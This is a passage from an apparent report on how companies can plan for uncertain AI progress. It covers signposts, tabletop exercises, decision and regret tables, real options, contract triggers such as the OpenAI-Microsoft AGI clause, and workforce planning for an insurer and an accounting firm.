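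The exam record is the easiest of the four to observe, but it is useless as a signpost because the firm would see it in every scenario. Few real events would occur in only one scenario, so the team has to judge how much more likely an event is in one than in another. If it thinks the clients' demand is three times as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one, seeing that demand favours the fast scenario by 3 to 1. The team can make this judgement without agreeing on how likely either scenario was to begin with.

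Most benchmark scores have the same weakness as the exam. They are easy to obtain and updated often, but they have been rising quickly for years with little visible effect on employment. The firm would learn more from a benchmark whose tasks resembled its own work, including problems such as missing receipts and clients who don't answer emails.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before bears more directly on the fast scenario, because it concerns the pace of AI development itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

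Suppose the accounting firm had expected agents to master its tax returns in four years, at the end of 2030, if AI kept improving at the old pace. At 1.3 times that pace, agents would master them in early 2030; at twice the pace, at the end of 2028; and at three times the pace, in the spring of 2028. All three dates are earlier than the firm expected, so the estimate is a good reason to bring the fast scenario forward, but the earliest and latest are almost two years apart.

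The estimate also applies better to some of the firm's work than to the rest. As Lorica notes, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Preparing a tax return is closer to such a task than advising a family that is quarrelling over its business. The speed-up also looks smaller once other developers' models are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. A firm that buys its software from several suppliers should therefore plan around a wider range. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the matter. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

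Anyone recording such a signpost should copy it from the original assessment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It doesn't mention that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks, which is what an employer most needs to know. Relying on developers' own warning thresholds instead is also risky. Given METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models, a firm that waited for an announcement could have been months late.

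Another candidate is how well AI agents work together. Imas, Koh and Legg argue in their essay that this may bring the most visible change to the economy. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) go further in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, another DeepMind Institute essay, and suggest that AGI itself may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model.

Both essays offer arguments without measurements, but researchers have begun to test the idea. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise. The researchers tried it on tasks in mathematics, finance, science and other fields. Their results support the idea that a group of agents can improve through better rules as well as stronger models. If so,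 AI could become much more useful to the accounting firm in a given year even if no model's test scores improved.

An audit, for example, depends on coordination. One person requests documents, another tests them, a third reviews the tests, and all of them have to know what the others have already checked. With its clients' permission, the firm could give a group of agents the files from last year's audits and count how often a person has to step in to pass information along or settle a contradiction. Repeated every quarter, this trial would probably be more reliable than any public signpost, because it measures the work the firm is paid for. It doesn't measure what clients and regulators will accept, so the firm has to track that separately, and could use METR's estimate to decide how often to check.

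### Tabletop exercises

Companies can practice deciding what to do when a signpost appears by running a tabletop exercise, a guided role-play in which participants make decisions inside a scenario. According to *Rehearsing the Future*, the essentials are that people play the parties involved under time pressure, and that the consequences of their decisions combine in unexpected ways.

The accounting firm could rehearse a scenario in an afternoon in 2026. In the scenario, it is March 2028, and the firm's largest tax client wants a 60% price cut by Friday because a competitor has offered it. The managing partner, the head of tax and the finance director have forty minutes to answer. Then the facilitator reveals that six other clients have heard about the offer. The partners may discover that nobody knows who can approve a cut of that size, or that the head of tax would agree to it before the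 finance director had worked out the cost.

RAND runs exercises like this, and its *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and international partners. In one version, the players are senior members of the US National Security Council. A facilitator in the role of national security adviser leads them through a crisis, and they have to recommend a response to the president. RAND designs each scenario to be both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to transformative AI, so the players have to deal with the emergency and consider what it means for the next few years.

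*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) describes the games most relevant to companies. RAND held the 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, an economic crisis and one called Business and Civil Society. In the second, players played business and civil society leaders dealing with problems caused by AI (Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential*, 2026).

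Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. RAND's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. This suggests that an employer's fast scenario should not assume public retraining schemes will be ready in time. The agreement between the games is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND had built severe disruption into the scenarios, so players were likely to worry about it.

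RAND has also drawn advice for companies from a smaller set of exercises. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines five games with interviews and published research. It recommends that smaller companies using AI start by naming an executive responsible for it, listing where they use it, ranking those uses by risk, and making sure a person can override the AI where the consequences are serious. It also recommends that employers plan for moving and retraining workers. The accounting firm could have reached most of this without a game, but an exercise might reveal that the named executive has no authority over prices.

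The longest-running game about AI developers is Intelligence Rising, in which players run governments and technology companies that are racing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total. Someone from outside the project questioned the three senior facilitators in a structured way about what they had seen.

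The players who ran technology companies usually raced one another. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it less priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so no single winner emerged. Governments made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events. In all the games, players commonly stole AI models or the secrets behind them. Disruptions to chip supplies slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

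Some of these patterns could improve an ordinary company's scenarios. The accounting firm had assumed that AI software would always be available and cheap. A chip shortage in 2028 could make it expensive for a year, just after the firm had let its junior staff go. But the evidence for the patterns consists of recollections by the facilitators, who are also among the people reporting them. The game also starts from conditions that resemble a race, so the racing partly results from the design. It may be more telling that, after four years of games about rapid progress, the facilitators still often found it hard to accept what continued progress would imply, and executives who have thought about it for one afternoon will probably find it harder.

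Companies have used business war games for decades, for example to prepare for cyberattacks and supply failures. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues found relatively little academic research on them, perhaps because few academics have access to the large organisations that benefit most. Consultants and managers write most of the available accounts, and they have reasons to describe the games that went well.

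### "Day after" planning at AI developers and banks

Axios reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through what would follow a major AI disaster (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

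The executives worried most about the political reaction. They assumed that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI but would struggle, because the economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download many capable models. They prepared mainly by educating members of Congress, hoping to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

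Mills (2026) reports in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* that the largest American banks had plans to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating during a large attack. Providers of critical infrastructure must plan this way, so the banks' plans are weaker evidence of their private expectations than the developers' plans are of theirs. Such planning is also not entirely new. Federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms held their first joint simulation of an attack involving a critical AI system in June 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

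All of this is crisis response more than long-range strategy. It prepares a company for the first days or weeks after an event, and a bank could do it well without asking how many analysts it will need in 2030. But a crisis scenario can lead to a strategic one. Mills mentions an economist's suggestion that AI agents could cause a bank run by moving their users' cash into accounts that pay more interest. A crisis team would plan how to survive the run, while a foresight team would ask how the bank could fund its loans if agents kept moving cash this way and it could no longer rely on customers leaving money in low-interest accounts.

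### Why a game cannot give a probability

The designers of a game choose the event, and the players choose only how to respond, so RAND would learn no more about the chance of an economic crisis caused by AGI from 260 games than from 26. If partners at the accounting firm cut prices in eight out of ten games, that does not mean partners would do so 80% of the time in reality, because they played every game with the same colleagues and facilitator and with no money at stake.

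Girven, who helps run RAND's games, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". He treats the players' discussions, decisions and moments of hesitation as data on how people reason when technology moves faster than they can follow. The quality of that data depends on who plays. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. A partner would probably find it no easier to play the audit regulator. The firm would learn more by inviting a former regulator to play that role and having its own executives play themselves.

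Games can also distort the company's existing forecasts. Players who spend an afternoon acting out the loss of their largest client to an AI agent may come to think that loss more likely, even though they have learned nothing new about AI. The foresight team can check for this by asking players privately for their probabilities before the game and again a few weeks later. If the probabilities have risen and nobody can name a new fact that explains the rise, the team should keep the earlier ones.

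## From scenarios to strategy

The insurer could write three excellent scenarios and still build the wrong claims centre. Somebody has to estimate how each plan the board is about to approve would turn out in each scenario, and propose something better where it does badly. Jump Associates' *AI Doomsday Reports May Be Wrong. Still, They Might Save Your Company*, an article by the head of a strategy consultancy, advises leaders to imagine several futures and work out how they would thrive in any of them. This is hard because a plan that does very well in one future usually gives something up in another. Most companies will have to accept plans that do tolerably well in all the scenarios and find ways to change course later.

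### Steps that work in every scenario

A robust action is a step that gives acceptable results in every scenario the company considered. The accounting firm could start offering some tax clients a fixed price per return, which makes sense in all three of its scenarios. In the fast and uneven scenarios, clients refuse to pay by the hour. In the slow one, software shortens the work on simple returns, so hourly billing would bring in less money. The firm would need a surcharge for clients whose records arrive late.

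In *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie call an action that benefits a company whatever happens a "no-regrets move", and give cost-cutting as an example. Few actions are that safe, and a company can call an action robust only across the scenarios it tested. If the accounting firm shrank its audit department to save money, it would benefit in the fast scenario but be short of auditors in the uneven one.

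Products can be robust in the same sense. Jump Associates gives the example of Adobe, which has been adding AI features to its design software since at least 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and trained its models on images that did not infringe copyright. Customers could use those features whether or not AI went on to transform design. The article doesn't connect the features to any scenario exercise, and its author sells this kind of advice.

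A company can also look for the conditions that would make a plan fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a RAND method called robust decision making, which does not require a best estimate of the future. Analysts run a model of the plan many times under very different assumptions to find which ones would make it fail.

The insurer can do a crude version by hand. Its $60 million centre opens at the start of 2028 and pays for itself by 2036, so it has to earn $7.5 million a year for eight years. This calculation ignores interest and assumes the building would normally be useful for fifteen years. If software cut the centre's yearly earnings by half, the insurer would still recover its money provided the cut came no earlier than 2029. For an 80% cut, the earliest date would be spring 2034, and if software made the centre worthless,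 it would be 2036. For this building, how much of the work software would leave for people matters more than whether capable software arrives in 2029 or 2031.

### Choosing among three plans

The foresight team now offers the board three plans. Under Plan A, the insurer assumes slow progress and builds the full centre. Under Plan B, it hedges by building a smaller centre that it can extend and running a serious trial of claims software. Under Plan C, it bets on fast progress, builds no centre and spends most of the money on automation. Progress counts as fast if software settles at least half of the motor claims without an employee by the end of 2030.

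The finance director scores each result in proportion to profit, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. Plan A scores 100 if progress is slow and 0 if it is fast. Plan B scores 85 and 50, and Plan C 40 and 80. If *p* is the probability of fast progress, the expected scores are:

$$A = 100(1-p), \qquad B = 85(1-p) + 50p, \qquad C = 40(1-p) + 80p$$

Plans A and B are equal when 100 − 100*p* = 85 − 35*p*, at a probability of about 23%. B and C are equal when 85 − 35*p* = 40 + 40*p*, at exactly 60%. Plan A is therefore best below 23%, B between 23% and 60%, and C above 60%.

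| | Slow | Fast | Expected score at 10% | At 30% | At 60% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 0 | 90 | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| Plan B | 85 | 50 | 81.5 | 74.5 | 64 | 30 |
| Plan C | 40 | 80 | 44 | 52 | 64 | 60 |

The three probabilities in the table come from the superforecasters, the AI experts and the insurer's automation team. The superforecasters should prefer Plan A and the AI experts Plan B, while the automation team should be indifferent between B and C. All the pooled estimates, from 29% to 41%, favour B, so the board doesn't need to decide how much weight each group deserves. It would have to if the pooled estimates fell on both sides of 23%.

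Without Plan B, the board would have built the full centre at any probability below about 43%, the point at which Plans A and C score the same. A foresight team can sometimes do more good by inventing a better plan than by improving the forecast. But the hedge has to be cheap. If the smaller centre cost so much more per desk that Plan B scored 70 in the slow future, Plan B would be best only between 37.5% and 50%. It would never be best if it scored below 62.5.

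Boards that will not trust any probability can instead compare each plan's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best plan for the future that occurs. Plan A's regret is 0 points if progress is slow and 80 if it is fast. Plan B's regrets are 15 and 30, and Plan C's are 60 and 0. Plan B has the smallest worst-case regret, at 30 points.

Adding a plan that nobody intends to choose can change which plan this rule picks. Suppose someone adds a reckless Plan D that scores 0 in the slow future and 140 in the fast one. Plan D raises the best possible result in the fast future, so the largest regrets become 140 for A, 90 for B, 60 for C and 100 for D. The rule now picks Plan C, although nothing about A, B or C has changed. An executive who wanted to automate could get the board to favour Plan C by adding such a plan to the list. Regret is useful for seeing how badly a plan could go, but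 the board should check that it might adopt every plan on the list.

### Paying to decide later

Plan B does well partly because the insurer can put off deciding on the rest of the building. Courtney and colleagues call this an option, a modest first investment that lets a company expand or shrink its commitment later. Chemical companies, for example, may buy the right to license an unproven technology within a set time, or refit a few plants, before rebuilding all their plants around the technology. McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategy under uncertainty*, another version of the same article, describes a telecommunications company that had to decide in the early 1990s whether to spend $1 billion on broadband cable. No survey could measure demand for services that did not exist yet, but the company could learn from small trials and gain a head start if demand appeared.

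Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows with a simple example why it can be worth waiting even when a project looks profitable. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the two choices are worth:

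$$\text{Build now:}\quad -800 + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac{100}{1.1^{t}} = 300$$

$$\text{Wait a year:}\quad 0.5\left(-\frac{800}{1.1} + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{150}{1.1^{t}}\right) \approx 386$$

Building now makes money on average, but the company gains $86 by waiting, because it can avoid building a factory that would be worth only $550. Waiting brings this gain only if the company cannot get its money back after building and can still build later. Waiting also costs a year's sales, so if the factory cost less than $642, the company should build immediately. It might also have to hurry if a competitor was about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

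The value of waiting for news about AI also depends on how long the news takes to arrive. If the widget price changed after three years instead of one, waiting would be worth $319, still more than building now. If it changed after four years, waiting would be worth $290, less than building now. The insurer has a good reason to delay if a trial will show within eighteen months whether software can settle its claims. If it wouldn't know until 2031, it would probably do better to build something modest now.

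### Triggers and their owners

Options expire, and busy executives forget them. McKinsey Quarterly recommends reviewing them whenever an important uncertainty is settled and at least every six months, twice as often as most companies revise their plans. A more dependable method is to set triggers, which are signposts that the company has tied in advance to a decision and to the person who must make it.

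The accounting firm could use some of the signposts from its scenarios:

| Area | Signpost | Owner | Decision within thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Five of the twenty largest clients demand a fixed price per return | Head of tax | Whether to offer fixed prices to every client |
| Investment | Agents complete nine in ten trial returns without correction | Finance director | Whether to give up a floor of the office when the lease allows |
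| Contracts | The main AI supplier raises its price by a quarter | Head of purchasing | Whether to move work to a second supplier |
| Place in the industry | The regulator accepts audit tests run by software alone | Managing partner | Whether to sell such audits or to check other firms' software |

Each trigger has to fire early enough to leave time to act. If the insurer needs its extension by January 2031 and the builders need eighteen months, the board must decide by the middle of 2029. A signpost that the board checks at the end of 2029 would be too late to help, however accurate it was.

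Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a strategic response. They point out that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, but no single one of these events changed policy much. Nobody can specify the right threshold far in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances that planners can't foresee. Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers for reassessment. For example, if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, planners should revisit any assumption that rests on long timelines. This is why the owners in the table have to make a decision but may choose to change nothing, as long as they explain why in writing.

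Microsoft's online service MSN shows how a trigger can change a product. McKinsey Quarterly recounts that Microsoft launched MSN as a closed network, then compared its subscriber numbers with the internet's and studied what its early customers did there. These measurements could show whether the closed network was a mistake. When it became clear that open networks would win, Microsoft rebuilt the service around the internet.

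### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft was later party to the best-known attempt to use AGI itself as a trigger. For years, its agreement with OpenAI said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is adequate for a mission statement but too vague for a contract in which one side gains by declaring that AGI has been achieved.

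The companies tried several fixes. According to press reports that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold is easier to measure than the charter's definition, but it measures commercial success, which could come long before or long after human-level ability. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI, so a declaration of AGI would affect less than before.

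Six months later, the companies tied the end of revenue sharing to a date instead of the earlier trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft, up to a total limit, would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause.

If two companies with this much expertise and money gave up on an AGI trigger, an insurer should not put one in a software contract. It could instead use a measurable trigger, such as the share of motor claims that the supplier's software settles without correction. If the share passed 50%, the insurer could renegotiate the price. An independent auditor would measure the share, and the contract would end on a fixed date regardless. The insurer can use this clause in every scenario because nobody has to agree on what AGI is.

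### BCG's argument against planning for AGI

In a 2026 article, BCG argues that companies should mostly leave AGI out of their plans. It defines the term strictly, as AI with a virtuoso's skill across all human cognitive abilities. Such a system would also soon absorb an organisation's unwritten knowledge. BCG writes that leaders "cannot really prepare for true AGI", because it would make knowledge work obsolete and wipe out competitive advantage in large parts of the economy.

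BCG wants companies to plan for AI that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, with people still overseeing it and doing what it can't. It gives several reasons to expect this unevenness to last. Good training text is running out, today's models generally don't learn on the job, and there may not be enough chips or electricity for much larger training runs. AI has also improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much office work can't be checked quickly. BCG also cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is weaker evidence, because AI experts have recently underestimated progress.

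The article presents its advice as a form of Pascal's wager, but BCG's reasoning is almost the reverse. Pascal argued that someone unsure whether God exists should live as a believer, because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is small. He let the most extreme outcome decide the matter, while BCG sets aside the most extreme outcome, AGI, because a company can do nothing about it. Preparing for uneven AI helps a company if AI stays uneven and makes no difference if AGI arrives, so the company should prepare for uneven AI whatever the chance of AGI.

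This argument is valid if two premises hold: nothing a firm does matters if AGI comes, and no outcome between uneven AI and AGI matters. The insurer's three plans illustrate the first premise. If all three scored the same in the fast future, Plan A would be best whenever the probability of that future was below 100%.

The premise only has to be approximately true. Plan B gives up 15 points in the slow future. If it saves *S* points in the fast one, it beats Plan A once the probability of fast progress exceeds 15 / (15 + *S*). With a saving of 5 points, the probability must exceed 75%, and BCG's conclusion would still hold for most people. With the 50 points in the insurer's example, the threshold falls to 23%. The argument therefore depends on how much a company can save, which BCG does not estimate.

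Preparing could help a company a good deal, even if the company is still badly hurt. BCG points out that even companies with strong positions in physical goods would suffer if many of their customers lost their jobs. But if two furniture makers each lost 40% of their sales, the one with little debt could survive a slump that bankrupted the other. A firm that expects its expertise to become worthless can also avoid ten-year leases and pay out its profits to shareholders while it still has them, without needing to understand the economy that would follow.

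The second premise is harder to defend, because BCG itself describes an intermediate outcome. Governments might restrict AGI to a few public bodies and approved commercial uses, leaving everyone else with uneven AI. BCG concludes that most companies could then keep planning for uneven AI, but an insurer whose main competitor won approval to use AGI would need a different plan. AI could also match skilled people at most cognitive work without matching a virtuoso at everything. In the fast scenario for the accounting firm, it still needs 210 people, and much depends on what it sells and to whom.

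### BCG's earlier advice on companies run by AI

In 2025 BCG advised companies to prepare for something close to the future it now sets aside. It asked readers to imagine an insurance executive who wakes up to news of a competitor with no employees. The new insurer charges half as much and settles claims in minutes, and within hours the executive's company has lost much of its market value. BCG did not know whether such firms were five or fifteen years away but thought chief executives should take them seriously.

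It recommended that existing companies rebuild their main processes around AI agents, make the most of skills such as empathy and taste, and find ways to serve the new firms as well as compete with them. A manufacturer could make and deliver what an AI-run company designs and sells. An established insurer could guarantee the policies of an AI-run one, whose customers might doubt that it would pay their claims. The established insurer could treat this as an option, guaranteeing a small number of policies for a year to learn what the risk is worth.

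The two articles are partly compatible. The AI-run firms in the 2025 article still needed factories, human founders to sign documents, and partners whom customers trusted, and BCG warned that some human advantages would wear away. But a firm without employees would need far more capable AI than the uneven kind in the 2026 article, where people spend most of their time on work that AI does badly. If an older company could still earn money by lending such a firm its reputation, there is a future between the two in the wager in which the company's choices matter.

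BCG could reply that its idea of uneven AI covers all of this. In that case the advice is sound, but companies would still need to plan for short timelines, because AI that does nine-tenths of a company's work by 2030 would count as uneven. The insurer would still have to decide what to build. BCG is probably right that a detailed plan for the most extreme future would be a waste of time. But McKinsey Quarterly warns managers not to give up on analysis even when they can't list the possible outcomes. Its example is companies that considered investing in Russia in 1992, when nobody could predict the country's property laws. They could still ask what they would have to believe for an investment to make sense, and look for signs that it was true.

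### RAND's principles for strategy

Sarma and colleagues disagree with BCG partly because they use a less demanding definition of AGI, as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Under that definition, companies could still have plenty of decisions to make after AGI arrives. The researchers end with four principles. Planners should treat the shift towards earlier forecasts as a real signal, accept that experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the matter, give priority to investments that are valuable across scenarios, and match the timing of each response to the kind of change it deals with.

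The last principle is the most useful for a company setting triggers. RAND wrote it for governments, advising them to base security measures on what AI has been shown to do, support research continuously, and adjust economic policy as effects on wages and jobs appear. An insurer might likewise tighten its fraud checks as soon as AI can forge a convincing repair bill, without waiting for the first forged claim. It could run software trials every year regardless of the forecasts, and hold off on cutting prices until customers started to leave, provided it had already worked out how low it could go. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about preparing public programmes, which take years to build and would come too late if governments began only when people lost their jobs.

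They also ask decision-makers to say openly which plans depend on a particular timeline. A board paper for the claims centre could state on its first page that the investment assumes people will still handle a substantial share of claims until 2034. The directors would then know what assumption they were relying on, and a later board would know when to reconsider the investment. Under the shortest timelines, many preparations would not be ready in time, so Sarma and colleagues recommend starting now with whatever a planner can finish quickly.

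### The case made to grantmakers

Charitable foundations face the same choice, though they don't have to make a profit. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Chris Conrad (2026) argues that foundations working on animal welfare, global health and similar causes have not adapted their grants to short timelines. Conrad, who funds work on alternatives to meat, puts the chance that AI transforms the world within one to six years at 50% or more, and is about 70% confident that some version of the argument is right.

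The argument rests on expected value. Some grants might do ten to a hundred times as much good as a foundation normally requires, but only if transformative AI arrives soon. If such a grant did ten times the usual good in that case and none otherwise, a 25% chance of AI arriving soon would make it worth two and a half ordinary grants, and a 10% chance would make it worth one. In Conrad's own field, for example, if AI greatly speeds up research on meat grown from cells, scientists will no longer be the main constraint, and companies will be waiting for regulators to approve their products. A foundation that expects this should spend more on regulatory work now.

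Conrad also gives the example of global health and climate funders, which in 2023 and 2024 largely failed to prepare for a second Trump presidency, although it had roughly an even chance of happening. The administration then dismantled the US Agency for International Development and much of the country's main climate law. An even chance was already enough to justify a contingency plan, so the funders did not need a better forecast.

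The weak point is the size of the payoff. Nobody has measured whether a grant would do ten times as much good in a world transformed by AI, and if the figure were a hundred times, a 1% chance of that world would be enough to justify the grant. Sarma and colleagues make a similar objection to the claim that preparing too little is always worse than preparing too much. They say it can justify almost any level of spending. Conrad avoids this problem by suggesting, more modestly, that a foundation favour grants within its existing programmes that would still be useful under short timelines. Many of those would be worth making anyway. A company could choose among its research projects in the same way, but it would also have to ask whether it would benefit itself or only its customers would.

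### The cost of preparing too early

A company also loses out if it prepares for fast progress that doesn't come. In the slow future, Plan C would lose the insurer 60 points, mostly because it would have too little room for claims staff it still needed. Sarma and colleagues observe that the harm from failing to prepare is vivid and easy to blame on someone, while the harm from excessive caution is spread out and slow to appear. For example, nobody can count the products a company never launched because it was saving its money for AGI.

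AI developers face this risk on the largest scale, because they have to reserve data centres a year or two before they need them. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dario Amodei said he expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why Anthropic was not then buying far more computing power. Amodei replied that the company's revenue had been growing tenfold each year, stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, and would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if that growth continued. But he said that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy, and that being one year early would be enough to destroy the company.

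Anthropic therefore hedged by buying enough computing capacity to serve strong growth, though not the full tenfold rate, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. Within months it ran short. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter. The headline overstates this, because growth of 80 times a year means that revenue roughly tripled in the quarter, which matches the rise from $10 billion to the $30 billion a year that the article gives.

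Customers complained about tighter usage limits, and some cancelled their subscriptions, though software bugs had also made the service worse. Anthropic then rented all 220,000 Nvidia processors in Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI. This made Anthropic partly dependent on Musk, a competitor who had called it "misanthropic and evil".

The episode shows how different the two mistakes were, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic bought the right amount. Buying too little lost the company some customers and some pride, but it could fix much of the problem within a month, whereas buying too much could have put it out of business. Another company may face the opposite risk, so for each plan it should ask which mistake it could recover from. Anthropic's quick fix also depended on a rival having a data centre to spare. An insurer that let its experienced claims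 handlers go two years too soon could not replace them within a month.

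## Planning hiring and training

The accounting firm has 600 professional staff and would need 570, 210 or 440 in 2031 under its three scenarios. The head of recruitment can't work out from these totals how many graduates to hire next autumn. The foresight team has to split jobs into tasks and estimate which tasks software will take over, and when, before it can say how many people the firm should hire, retrain or move.

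### From tasks to jobs

The team starts with the tax department, which has 300 people in the current plan. Staff record the hours they spend on each task for a few weeks in the busy season and a few weeks in the quiet season, and the team converts those hours into full-time jobs. For each task, the team then asks what software will be able to do by 2031 and how much of that the firm's clients, regulator and liability insurer will accept.

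| Task in the tax department | Jobs in the current plan | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and sorting clients' records | 75 | 75 | 8 |
| Preparing returns | 120 | 50 | 6 |
| Checking returns | 45 | 55 | 16 |
| Answering clients' questions | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Disputes and unusual cases | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 300 | 240 | 60 |

In the slow scenario, software takes over more than half the work of preparing returns, but the department shrinks by only a fifth because collecting records takes as long as before and checking returns takes longer.

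The team should measure the work that AI takes over in hours rather than cases. *The AI reskilling paradox* (2025), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, reports that the delivery company DHL has a voicebot that handles about a million calls a month and resolves around half of them without a person. Those calls may account for much less than half the work. If they would have taken an employee three minutes each and the others take nine, the bot saves a quarter of the time employees would have spent on calls.

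A firm's own time records are a better guide to the tasks in a job than job advertisements, which are convenient but leave out work such as a tax accountant's repeated calls to a client about a missing receipt. The Burning Glass Institute (2026), an American labour market research group, used advertisements to study entry-level technology work, examining more than 500 skills across 52 job titles.

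Interviews with managers can mislead in the other direction. In BCG's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Your Workforce Strategy. Are You Ready?* (2025), one technology executive reports that product managers now cover four to six times as much ground as before. An employer who took that literally might cut four out of five product managers, but the claim comes from one person, who did not say how well the product managers did the extra work.

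### From jobs to hires

Suppose the firm now employs 280 people in tax, 180 in audit and 140 in advice, and 12% of its staff leave each year. If it hired nobody for five years, about half of the current staff would still be there at the end of 2031.

| | Staff left in 2031 without hiring | Needed in slow | Needed in fast | Needed in uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 148 | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| Audit | 95 | 180 | 60 | 200 |
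| Advice | 74 | 150 | 90 | 180 |

To reach the 300 tax staff in its current plan, the firm would have to hire about 39 people a year. In the slow scenario, it would have to hire about 23 a year. In the other two scenarios, it would have 88 too many tax accountants even if it stopped hiring immediately.

The head of tax can set the intake one year at a time, and reconsider it sooner if one of the firm's triggers is met. If the firm hires 23 tax accountants in 2027 and the fast scenario comes about, roughly 14 of them will still be there in 2031, so the surplus will be 102 instead of 88. That is a modest increase to accept in return for having enough staff if progress is slow.

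Relying on people to leave is risky because they stay when other jobs are scarce. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse American payroll records and find that both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 among workers of all ages. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues likewise report in *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, that fewer permanent contracts are ending. If only 6% of the firm's tax accountants left each year, 205 would remain in 2031 and the surplus in the fast scenario would be 145. Other accounting firms would also be least likely to hire the surplus accountants in that scenario.

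Moving people between departments would help much more in the uneven scenario than in the fast one. In the uneven scenario, audit and advice together would be 211 people short, so every surplus tax accountant who could learn the work would have a job. In the fast scenario, tax and audit together would have 123 people too many, and advice would have only 16 vacancies. The firm could honestly promise to retrain everyone only in the uneven scenario, so it should set aside money for redundancy pay as well as courses.

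Qualifications also limit who can move into a new role. McKinsey's research institute estimates that 11 million American workers in shrinking occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast employers automate. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) calculates that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification. If an audit qualification takes three years, a tax accountant the firm needs as an auditor in 2031 has to start training by 2028, before the firm can be sure which scenario it is in.

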